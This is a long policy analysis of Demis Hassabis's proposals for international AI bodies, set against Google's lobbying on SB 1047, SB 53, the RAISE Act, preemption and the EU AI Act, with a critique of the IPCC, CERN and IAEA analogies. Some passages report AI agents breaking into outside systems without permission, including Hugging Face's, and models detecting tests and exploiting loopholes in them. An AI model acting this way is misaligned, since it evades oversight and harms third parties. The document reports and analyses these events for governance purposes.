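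Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* criticised Google more broadly for "helping define what counts as an AI problem". Companies often suggest definitions to regulators, and a legislature can change them. The criticism is more persuasive for the frontier threshold, because the abilities Google listed all concern attacks that a person might carry out with a model's help. A model that deceived its testers or escaped from a closed test environment would not cross the threshold for that reason alone, although FARO could write rules about such behaviour for its members.

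### Google's version and Hassabis's

Google proposed a standards body before Hassabis did in his July essay, so it is misleading to describe the idea as only his personal view. Both proposals include industry funding, federal oversight, salaries high enough to attract experts and a threshold based on what models can do. Google wrote that it had drawn on Google DeepMind's work on frontier governance, and Hassabis had been discussing his plan in private for months. He may well have shaped the company's paper, but the publication dates don't show who influenced whom.

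The two plans differ most in how they would oversee models. Hassabis wanted the new body to test models directly from the start and eventually to require them to pass before release. Google proposed starting with audits of procedure, and wrote only that companies "could be required" to submit their models for substantive audits in the longer term. Walker's announcement described the audits as voluntary.

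Google's 2026 paper also leaves out the slowdown that Hassabis thought the body might have to coordinate. In 2023 the company had written that calls for a halt were "unlikely to be successful or effective". That practical objection would be weaker if every frontier developer belonged to the body.

Two weeks after Hassabis's essay, Walker discussed FARO on the podcast *Scaling Laws* with Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who had once been a legal assistant at Google (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Neither man mentioned Hassabis. Frazier presented FARO as Google's proposal, and Walker compared its approval to the Good Housekeeping seal, an American mark for consumer products. Hassabis had made the same point in April with the British kitemark.

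Frazier also asked whether the world needed an international scheme first, with American rules following from it, which was roughly the order Hassabis had suggested in 2023. Walker preferred "parallel tracks". He welcomed planned talks between the United States and China, but wanted the leading laboratories to agree on standards and other countries to join later. In the white paper, Google had hoped that foreign governments would automatically accept models that FARO had verified. This resembles the earlier idea of home-government testing, except that a private American body would do the verification.

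Google's public support for Hassabis's effort grew after he left his post as head of Google DeepMind. According to 凤凰网, a Google spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* in August that the safety of advanced models was vital to society and that Hassabis was uniquely placed to advance it. A month later Google was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the joint standards body.

Google had therefore adopted the core of his plan, but not all of its terms. The joint body would have no government overseer, so it also falls short of what Google had asked for in June, when it praised regulators subject to a government agency's "ultimate veto". Stan reported in late September that the companies had not specified the body's enforcement powers.

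### Part by part

The table compares Hassabis's proposals with Google's papers and speeches. It does not count Manyika's UN work as part of the company's position because he did it in a personal capacity.

| Part of Hassabis's proposals | Google's position | What Google asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Said nothing | Walker noted the UN advisory body's existence in November 2023, but the main policy papers do not ask for a panel |
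| Joint research effort | Backed something weaker | Shared computing power and data for researchers in allied countries, public money for safety research, and a small fund through the Frontier Model Forum |
| Monitoring agency | Backed something weaker, and opposed some powers it might need | Tests by a developer's home government that other countries would accept; in 2025, generally no checkpoints on model development |
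| 2026 standards body | Endorsed the core | FARO, with federal oversight and audits, but without a slowdown power or direct testing of models by the body from the start |

Hassabis's proposals and Google's requests differ much less for the near term. In August 2024 Hassabis advised governments to begin by updating their rules for sectors such as health and transport, as Google had asked sector regulators to do a year earlier. He wanted "nimble" regulation, and Walker used the same word for FARO. Both Hassabis and the company rejected a pause in 2023, and both wanted government experts to test frontier models while the science of testing improved.

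Hassabis saw these measures as a beginning, with a joint project to follow in the last years before AGI. Google's papers propose no equivalent later stage. The March 2025 submission cites progress towards AGI as a reason for "new efforts to ensure American leadership and national security", then proposes technical standards, evaluations and agreements with aligned countries.

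## How Google lobbied on binding rules

A company can support sensible regulation in a policy paper without accepting any particular duty, but a bill with deadlines and penalties forces it to choose whether to accept specific ones. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York, the European Union and Congress worked on rules for developers of frontier models, and Google would have had to obey all of them.

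Google took few of the positions on record in its own name, and most of the evidence comes from trade associations. Google is a member of CCIA, and Tech:NYC represents it in New York. *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), a dossier by the campaign group Tech Oversight, quotes a 2016 *Wired* profile that lists Google among the backers of a third association, TechNet. Each association takes positions that many companies can accept, and Google says on its transparency page that supporting a group does not mean endorsing its whole agenda. However, Google does not appear to have published a dissent on any of these measures.

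| Measure | Google's own position | Groups it belongs to or backs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Opposed it by letter | CCIA backed a veto | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | None known | CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless amended | Became law, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Lobbied on it; position not disclosed | CCIA and Tech:NYC asked for a veto | Became law in weaker form, December 2025 |
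| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Wanted national rules to override state laws on frontier models | CCIA favours one national rulebook | Senate removed it, July 2025 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Criticised both, signed the code | CCIA's European office asked for a pause | Both in effect |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | None known | TechNet welcomed the idea of a federal framework | Sponsors rewriting it, November 2026 |

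### California

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt to regulate frontier models. The bill put duties on developers and on the companies that rent them computing power, and set up a state body to oversee them (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). The March 2024 version required developers to determine that a powerful model was safe before starting to train it. Wiener later softened the bill. The final text covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down completely and a yearly independent audit.

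The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a business coalition against the March version of the bill. It argued in a letter that the federal government should handle AI safety and that the bill's demands were "vague and impractical" (CalChamber, 2024). In a second letter in September, CalChamber and its allies asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. They objected to "unrealistic guarantees", liability "regardless of culpability", shutdown mandates and rules requiring computing providers to verify their customers' identities (CalChamber, 2024). CCIA published both letters. The last objection mattered to Google both as a developer of models and as a company that rents out computing power.

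Google, Meta and Microsoft each wrote to lawmakers directly. LAist reported that the companies said little in these long letters about the bill's whistleblower protections, and that Google declined to comment on them. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some from Google DeepMind, publicly asked Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it targeted large models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Google had similarly argued that existing agencies should regulate uses of AI.

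Hassabis does not appear to have commented on SB 1047. The coalition's preference for federal rules fits his view that restricting AI in one place does little for safety overall. Its other objections are harder to reconcile with his proposed monitoring agency, which would also have to decide whether a model was safe enough and would be of little use if nobody could then stop an unsafe one. If Google shared those objections, giving the same powers to an international agency instead of California would not have resolved them.

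Wiener tried again with SB 53. After the veto, Newsom had commissioned a report from AI experts, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* traced the new bill's emphasis on transparency to that report. According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, release reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

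Even so, the California State Assembly's analysis listed two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opposing the bill outright, and three others, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, as opposing it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. According to the analysis, late amendments might have made some of these positions out of date. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented it as a way to protect the public while still encouraging innovation.

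The resistance to SB 53 is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's proposal than the opposition to SB 1047, even though SB 53 is the milder law. A scientific panel would need information that only the companies hold, and SB 53 makes some of it public. However, the associations' opposition was conditional, and nothing on record shows what Google wanted changed.

### New York

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, went further than SB 53. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described it as mainly a transparency bill that required safety testing and incident reports. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

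Within days, CCIA (2025) asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, arguing that it would make developers liable for what other people did with their tools. Tech:NYC also urged a veto, according to the National Law Review. That December, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their state lobbying money on bills like this one. The spending is good evidence that Google cared about the act, but it does not show which clauses Google wanted to remove.

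Hochul responded by proposing to replace nearly the whole text with California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her version dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models and replaced the legislature's threshold of $100 million in computing costs with one of $500 million in revenue, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). The new threshold made no difference to Google, which is far above both.

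Evidence suggests that at least some of the rewritten clauses did not come from Google's lobbyists. In Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, people familiar with the talks said that Hochul's changes went beyond what Tech:NYC had sought, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. The compromise Hochul signed on 19 December kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and left out the release ban. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the law as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

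The release ban was the part of the RAISE Act closest to the plan Hassabis published seven months later, which required models to pass a test before release. Under the act, the developer first judged whether the ban applied, and the state attorney general could sue afterwards. Hassabis wanted outside testers to judge beforehand. A company could reasonably prefer his version, but it could not consistently support his plan and object to all release bans.

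### Overriding the states

For several years the industry's main request in Washington has been federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Google made this request under its own name in March 2025, when it told the Trump administration that national policy should override state laws affecting frontier models.

House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The *Financial Times* reported that June that lobbyists acting for Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and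 threatening some states' broadband funds. *The American Prospect* accused Big Tech of playing "a federal-state game", seeking federal obstacles to state rules while weakening those rules in the states.

The industry has a real complaint about state AI laws. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law, and a model released on the internet reaches all fifty states at once. CCIA's chief economist also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this is much weaker evidence. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

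The effect on oversight depends on whether Congress would replace the state laws with anything. Google paired its March request with a call for national testing of frontier models, though it did not want testing to become a general condition of developing them. The moratorium included no federal safety rules. By Hassabis's forecasts at the time, the ban might have lasted until after AGI arrived. The moratorium did not cover international bodies, and he took no known position on it. But it conflicts with his stated reason for wanting such bodies, that governments were moving too slowly.

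### Europe

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a test of how Google would treat an international inspector. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and the Commission's decisions apply in 27 countries.

*TIME* reported in June 2023 that Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the heaviest duties to fall on businesses that put a general-purpose model to a high-risk use, rather than on builders like themselves. The argument that a builder cannot foresee every use is decent, but it fails for dangers that come with the model itself, such as help with a cyberattack. The final Act put duties on both groups. Builders must document their models and have a policy on copyright, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report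 serious incidents.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on a new model by the time they release it, and usually to let independent evaluators examine the model. Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google confirms it will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that Google at first opposed the code as too harsh. Google agreed to sign on 30 July. Walker said that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but he was still "concerned that the AI Act and Code risk slowing down Europe's development" (Kroet, 2025). According to Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025), he objected specifically to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and "requirements that expose trade secrets".

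Meanwhile CCIA's European office had asked EU leaders to pause the Act altogether. Google, a CCIA member, was thus preparing to comply with a law that its trade group wanted delayed. Large companies commonly do both, so it is hard to judge Google's sincerity from either fact.

The objection about trade secrets would apply to any monitoring agency, including one like the IAEA. Yet Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing was a smaller concession than it may seem, since the Act was binding anyway and companies that don't sign have to prove their compliance some other way. The episode suggests that Google will argue for less supranational oversight but accept it when access to a large market depends on it. An international agency that couldn't close a market to Google would have less influence over it.

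### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on frontier models that combined transparency, audits and preemption of state law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Three weeks later, Google proposed an industry-funded regulator called FARO. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

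The bill uses the same starting threshold as FARO, 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Its duties grow with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Google had asked for versions of most of these in June, but it does not appear to have taken a public position on whether the bill should make them law. TechNet said that America needed a federal framework and called the June draft "a constructive starting point". In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer backed the audit requirement, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

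The hardest issue is again preemption. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If federal law gave a company three days to report an incident, for example, California could still require a report within one. This change helps supporters of strict rules, but it removes much of what the industry hoped to get in return for accepting audits. Google's response to it, if it makes one, will be better evidence of its priorities than its general support for a national standard.

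A Senate draft would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to stop a release, and an override of state laws. The power to stop a release resembles the required pass in Hassabis's July plan, except that government would hold it directly. Google has no known position on this draft either.

None of these bills would create or obstruct an international body, so Google's silence on them doesn't contradict Hassabis's three-institution proposal. But it is unclear whether the company would accept domestic audits like those he once imagined an international agency performing.

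### What the disclosures show

American law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report every quarter. Each report lists total spending, broad subject codes, specific issues and bills, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names, but not the positions taken. A typical entry might read "Generative AI and copyright" and then list several bills, without showing whether the lobbyist supported or opposed them.

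Alphabet spent roughly $15 million on federal lobbying in 2024. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, so Alphabet spent less than that in the same quarter.

Neither figure measures lobbying on AI, because a company reports one total for all subjects. Google has expensive problems besides AI, such as the case over its advertising technology business, in which a federal judge rejected a breakup in September 2026. Lobbying on AI can also be listed under copyright, trade, defence or science. The federal total leaves out the lobbying in Albany that Bloomberg Government described, and the associations file separate reports. An increase in Alphabet's spending could therefore come from an advertising case, and a decisive private meeting about an AI bill might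 barely change the total.

### Promises without penalties

Google has gone furthest in its voluntary commitments, which also came closest to Hassabis's own responsibilities. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except where that would increase the danger or reveal sensitive commercial information.

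Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days earlier. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. One is the ability to give substantial help with a biological or chemical attack. The company tests its models for early warning signs, and when a model approaches a level, the company is supposed to strengthen security around the weights and restrict what users can do. A revision in September 2025 added a level for harmful manipulation and gave more attention to models that might resist human control.

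Since February 2025, the framework has included an important escape clause, under which Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Hassabis gave the same collective problem as his reason for rejecting a one-sided pause. It's also a good argument for a monitoring agency, which could assure Google that its competitors were taking the same precautions.

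The first public dispute over these promises concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. It published a short model card, which describes a model and its tests, 22 days later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. A Google spokesperson told *TIME* that the company was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

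Google had a fair defence on the wording, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, but its answer did not address the main complaint. Although outside testing can make a model safer, people already using Gemini 2.5 Pro in early April could not see what the tests had found. Calling a model experimental also does not make it less capable. SB 53, the milder of the two Californian bills, has since narrowed the gap left by the voluntary Seoul promise by requiring large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

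Hassabis ran the unit that built Gemini, tested it and decided when to release it, so the lobbyists were not to blame for this episode. He had wanted outsiders to audit such systems one day, but his laboratory was slow to show them its results.

Government testers now have more access. In December 2025, Google DeepMind signed a wider research agreement with the UK institute that includes work on how to monitor a model's written reasoning. In May 2026 CAISI, the American institute, announced an agreement to test Google DeepMind's models before release, and similar ones with Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are the national half of the arrangement Hassabis outlined to Stebbings in April. But they are voluntary, so Google can withdraw, and neither institute can forbid a release.

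The pressure rose in September 2026, when Google and other companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In his call for a slowdown that month, Amodei promised outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic, and Altman said he would match that commitment. Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, supported the call but did not announce a similar commitment.

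On 29 September Google and five other companies signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and external auditors, with an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called the accord voluntary, and no law enforced the outside audits Google had accepted in principle. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Republican senators had just blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and that the Speaker of the House offered "steady hands" but no legislation after the White House meeting with AI executives.

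### An international agency

There is no public evidence that Google has lobbied for or against an international agency for AI. The closest document is a 2024 comment to the UN advisory body in which CCIA opposed rigid global governance.

The absence is weak evidence that Google was indifferent. Companies lobby hardest on measures that might pass, and no government has put forward a treaty to create such an agency. The UN also has no equivalent of the American disclosure system, so Google could have spoken to its officials without leaving a public record. Google spent money and signed letters over rules in Sacramento, Albany, Washington and Brussels, but it made no visible effort to get governments to build any of the three institutions that Hassabis recommended in 2023 as chief executive of its AI laboratory.

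## Whether the three analogies fit AI

Hassabis told the *Guardian* that no existing analogy applied directly to AI, but some of his three fit better than others. Governments have already adapted the IPCC model for AI. CERN and the IAEA have not had to handle software that gives its owner power and that anyone with access can copy, as their AI counterparts would.

### A scientific panel

The IPCC's main strength is that governments approve its summaries. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) points out that climate negotiators usually don't question the approved text, because their own governments agreed to it. If Washington and Beijing had both approved a summary on AI, their diplomats could start from its findings on, say, biological weapons instead of arguing about them again.

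The IPCC process is slow. Its last cycle took more than 700 selected authors eight years, and the current one should end in 2029 or 2030. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that in a single year AI agents went from reliably completing coding tasks that take a programmer under 10 minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approving IPCC reports has also become harder as climate change has grown more politicised.

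One reply is to speed up approval. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that expert working groups report twice a year and a committee of experts turn their work into an annual report. A separate advisory council would aim for consensus on the final text but could approve or amend it by a two-thirds majority, and members who disagreed could add footnotes. No single government could then block a sentence, but an outvoted government could disown the report. If that were the United States or China, the panel would lose much of the government backing that approval is meant to secure.

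The Carnegie Endowment (2024) doubted that any single body could do everything, because including more governments makes a panel slower and relying on peer-reviewed research excludes the latest information, which companies hold. It recommended several complementary efforts. Two now exist, and they differ in scope and in how they choose their experts (Bengio et al.; UN, *FAQ*).

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
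|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Came out of the 2023 Bletchley summit; covers general-purpose AI and, since 2026, only emerging risks at the frontier | A General Assembly resolution of August 2025; covers opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Members | A chair and more than 30 writers, plus advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations | 40 experts, with no more than two of any nationality |
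| Output | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between | Preliminary report in July 2026, first thematic brief that September, first comprehensive report due in 2027 |
| Pace | Yearly | Yearly, with briefs when the panel sees a need |
| Governments' part | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members, but do not approve the findings |

Both bodies gained speed by giving up government approval. On 21 September 2026 the UN panel published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the UN's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The IPCC could not have assessed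 an event within a season. However, the panel released the brief unedited, and Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

As a result, the UN panel and the safety report carry less political weight, above all in Washington. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus, but the vote to appoint its members in February 2026 was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the UN's record of the session. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes an American diplomat as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". The United States is also missing from the list of countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 safety report, though China is on it.

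Line-by-line approval might not have kept the Americans involved. The United States had approved IPCC summaries for decades before President Trump ordered it to leave that panel too.

Critics have also questioned the UN panel's independence. Oweke wrote that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Members must disclose such interests. A panel that excluded everyone with links to the industry would lose many of the people who know how frontier models work. Climate science has had much less of this problem because universities and public agencies do most of the research.

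The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for free markets, had the opposite worry in 2023, that a panel might grow into a body that approves models before release. The UN panel has no power to approve models or set rules. The timing problem that the UN (2026) described when it released the preliminary report is more troubling. Policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act. A yearly report shortens that delay but doesn't remove it, because the panel can only summarise existing research.

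### A joint research effort

A "CERN for AI" can mean a laboratory that studies the safety of other developers' models or, as in Hassabis's later remarks, one that builds AGI itself.

Chatham House, a London research institute, examined the safety laboratory in detail. The laboratory would need its own data centres and privileged access to companies' best models and their training data. It could then compare models from competing companies and produce tests and auditing tools. Companies have little reason to pay for such tools themselves because everyone benefits from them. The laboratory could also employ researchers who would rather not work for a technology company. A treaty like CERN's would give it steady public money and some protection from political pressure.

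Physics laboratories are slow to build. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on the Large Hadron Collider over a decade. Chatham House thought slow construction would be a smaller problem for AI, because an institute can add computer chips in batches. It was more concerned that companies would withhold important information. The laboratory would then be studying outdated systems, and good researchers might not want to work there. Some dangers also appear only when people use a model in a particular way, so a central laboratory would miss them however good its equipment was.

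Companies could also capture the laboratory by controlling what information it received. Chatham House saw some protection in CERN's rule of one vote per member state and in its mix of government and scientific delegates. But those rules would not give the laboratory access to Google's data centres. Chatham House noted that aerospace companies must share information to meet safety requirements, while AI companies had only made voluntary promises. If a safety laboratory needs a legal right of access to work, governments may have to pass some regulation first. That is a problem for the sequence Hassabis proposed in 2023, which put research before auditing.

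Some useful safety research on older or open models could begin without such a law. Chatham House concluded that the idea was credible for parts of safety research but might prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

#### Building AGI together

The case for a joint AGI project is that it would reduce competitive pressure. A company that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. If everyone who might build AGI worked on the same project, they could share the cost and take the time to understand each step, as Hassabis said he had once hoped.

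A CERN for AI would be expensive for a scientific project but modest by the AI industry's standards. *Building CERN for AI*, published in January 2025 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimated that a European institution would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, or €10–12 billion a year. That is about eight or nine times CERN's annual budget. In October 2026, Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* that Alphabet alone planned up to $205 billion of capital spending that year. The European plan would spend about a fifteenth as much each year, though some of Alphabet's spending is on ordinary cloud computing.

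The think tank replied that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources, had made rapid progress through better training methods, so the richest developer would not always win. That is a good argument for funding reliability research, where a new idea may matter more than another data centre. It gives less reason to think a public project could keep up with the frontier, because Google can use a cheaper training method too, and has more chips to run it on.

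The European plan would not end the race either, because without the American and Chinese developers the project would be one more competitor. Its designers wanted the institution to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the start, and eventually to be able to advance the world's most capable systems. The first members would be EU and neighbouring countries, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

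A project that did include them would concentrate power more than CERN ever has. Finding the Higgs boson gave no member state an advantage over another, but sole control of AGI might give one state an advantage over the rest. The United States seems unlikely to accept one vote among many over such a system, and if votes were allotted by money or computing power, smaller countries would be paying for something they did not control. The European plan partly addresses these problems with a board of member states, two independent expert boards and different levels of membership for sensitive work, but those arrangements suit countries that already trust one another.

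An AGI laboratory on one site would be easier to guard than the data centres of five companies, but a thief who got in could take the best model in the world. The laboratory could not be as open as CERN. Each new member state would make the project more legitimate but would also bring in more people who could pass on the weights.

The companies would have little reason to join voluntarily. Alphabet is spending heavily because it expects to own and sell what it builds. Governments could offer the companies cheap computing power, or make participation a condition of building models above a certain size. Requiring participation would probably work better, but it amounts to taking over part of an industry, and no government with a leading AI company has proposed it.

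Nobody has built either kind of laboratory. The national AI safety institutes, each with its own staff, do some of the testing that a joint safety laboratory would do. The EU has supported "AI factories", shared computing centres for researchers and start-ups, but computing investment in each was capped at €400 million. The think tank estimated that this would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, at a time when OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000.

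### A monitoring agency

The IAEA's bookkeeping works because stealing plutonium removes it from the stock. If someone steals 5 kg, the next inventory should come up 5 kg short. But if an employee copies a model's weights onto drives and walks out with them, the original files are still there. The opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock would all agree, and the material unaccounted for would be zero.

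An inspector would also struggle to say which models were dangerous. AI still has no counterpart of the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium. And unlike a reactor, a model can behave differently when it is being inspected. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year, because models more often detected that they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests.

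Supporters of monitoring reply that inspectors should count chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced processors, which only a few factories can make, and a data centre that holds them is hard to hide. The researcher Yonadav Shavit worked out one version of this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model made by DeepMind. It has three parts:

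1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run that is detailed enough to show inspectors how those weights came about.
3. Inspectors track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a country has *N* registered chips and uses *k* of them for a forbidden training run, the chance that a random sample of *s* chips includes at least one of them is roughly 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*s*. If 20,000 of a million chips were used for the run, a sample of only 200 would have a 98% chance of including one. The calculation assumes that the owner has not tampered with the chips and that all of them are registered, since smuggled chips would not be in the pool that inspectors sample.

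Much of the equipment still has to be developed. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues considered chips that could report their location, how they were connected and how much computing a training run used. That could reassure a rival without showing it the model or the data. The paper drew on a workshop of specialists and left open how to make such features work securely and on a large scale. The security has to be very good because the owner of a data centre has the chips for years and can take some of them apart.

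The larger difficulty is that training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate continues, a result that takes *C* operations today will take

*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

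operations after *t* months. A model that needed 10^26 operations, the starting threshold in Google's 2026 proposal, would need only 10^25 a little over two years later. After four years it would need about a sixty-fourth of the original amount. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more data centres, until it reached computers that universities and ordinary companies own.

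Initial training is also only part of what makes a model capable. Bengio and colleagues noted that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied afterwards, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A developer could therefore stay under a training limit and make the model more capable later. Inspectors could also monitor the chips that run models, but those chips serve millions of ordinary customers, so monitoring them all would raise much greater privacy problems.

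Counting chips could therefore help governments detect a large secret attempt to build a new frontier model, and they would need that ability to trust one another during a pause. It would do little about models whose weights are already public, because people can run those on a modest number of chips.

#### What the great powers would have to accept

Even perfect equipment would be useless without permission to install it. Nuclear inspection depends on a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted because it would stop other countries from getting the bomb. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, so an AI agency that exempted the leading powers' own programmes, as nuclear safeguards do, would miss the systems it was meant to inspect.

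Arms control between the United States and Russia is a closer precedent in this respect. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, each side could inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspectors checked missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than chips and impossible to copy, but the treaty shows that rivals sometimes accept each other's inspectors when both have something to gain.

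American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice that autumn. At a White House summit on 24 September, they agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a direct channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But they did not resolve their competition over technology, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

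When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side has explained how this would work.

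None of this gives either country a right to inspect the other. Neither a satellite nor a chip register would show whether a government had kept a promise about human involvement. The incident channel is more useful, because it could stop one side from mistaking an AI system's accident for an attack. It also has an encouraging precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, five years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they had just come close to nuclear war over Cuba, and it may take a serious AI accident to produce the same willingness to be inspected.

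### Who built the panels

Of the three bodies Hassabis proposed, the scientific panel has come closest to existing. Governments created two versions of it in under three years, although neither has the IPCC's approval procedure or the backing of the United States.

Hassabis's interview was well timed, just before the Bletchley summit, but others were also asking for a panel. There is no public evidence that he persuaded Rishi Sunak to adopt the idea or helped to design either body.

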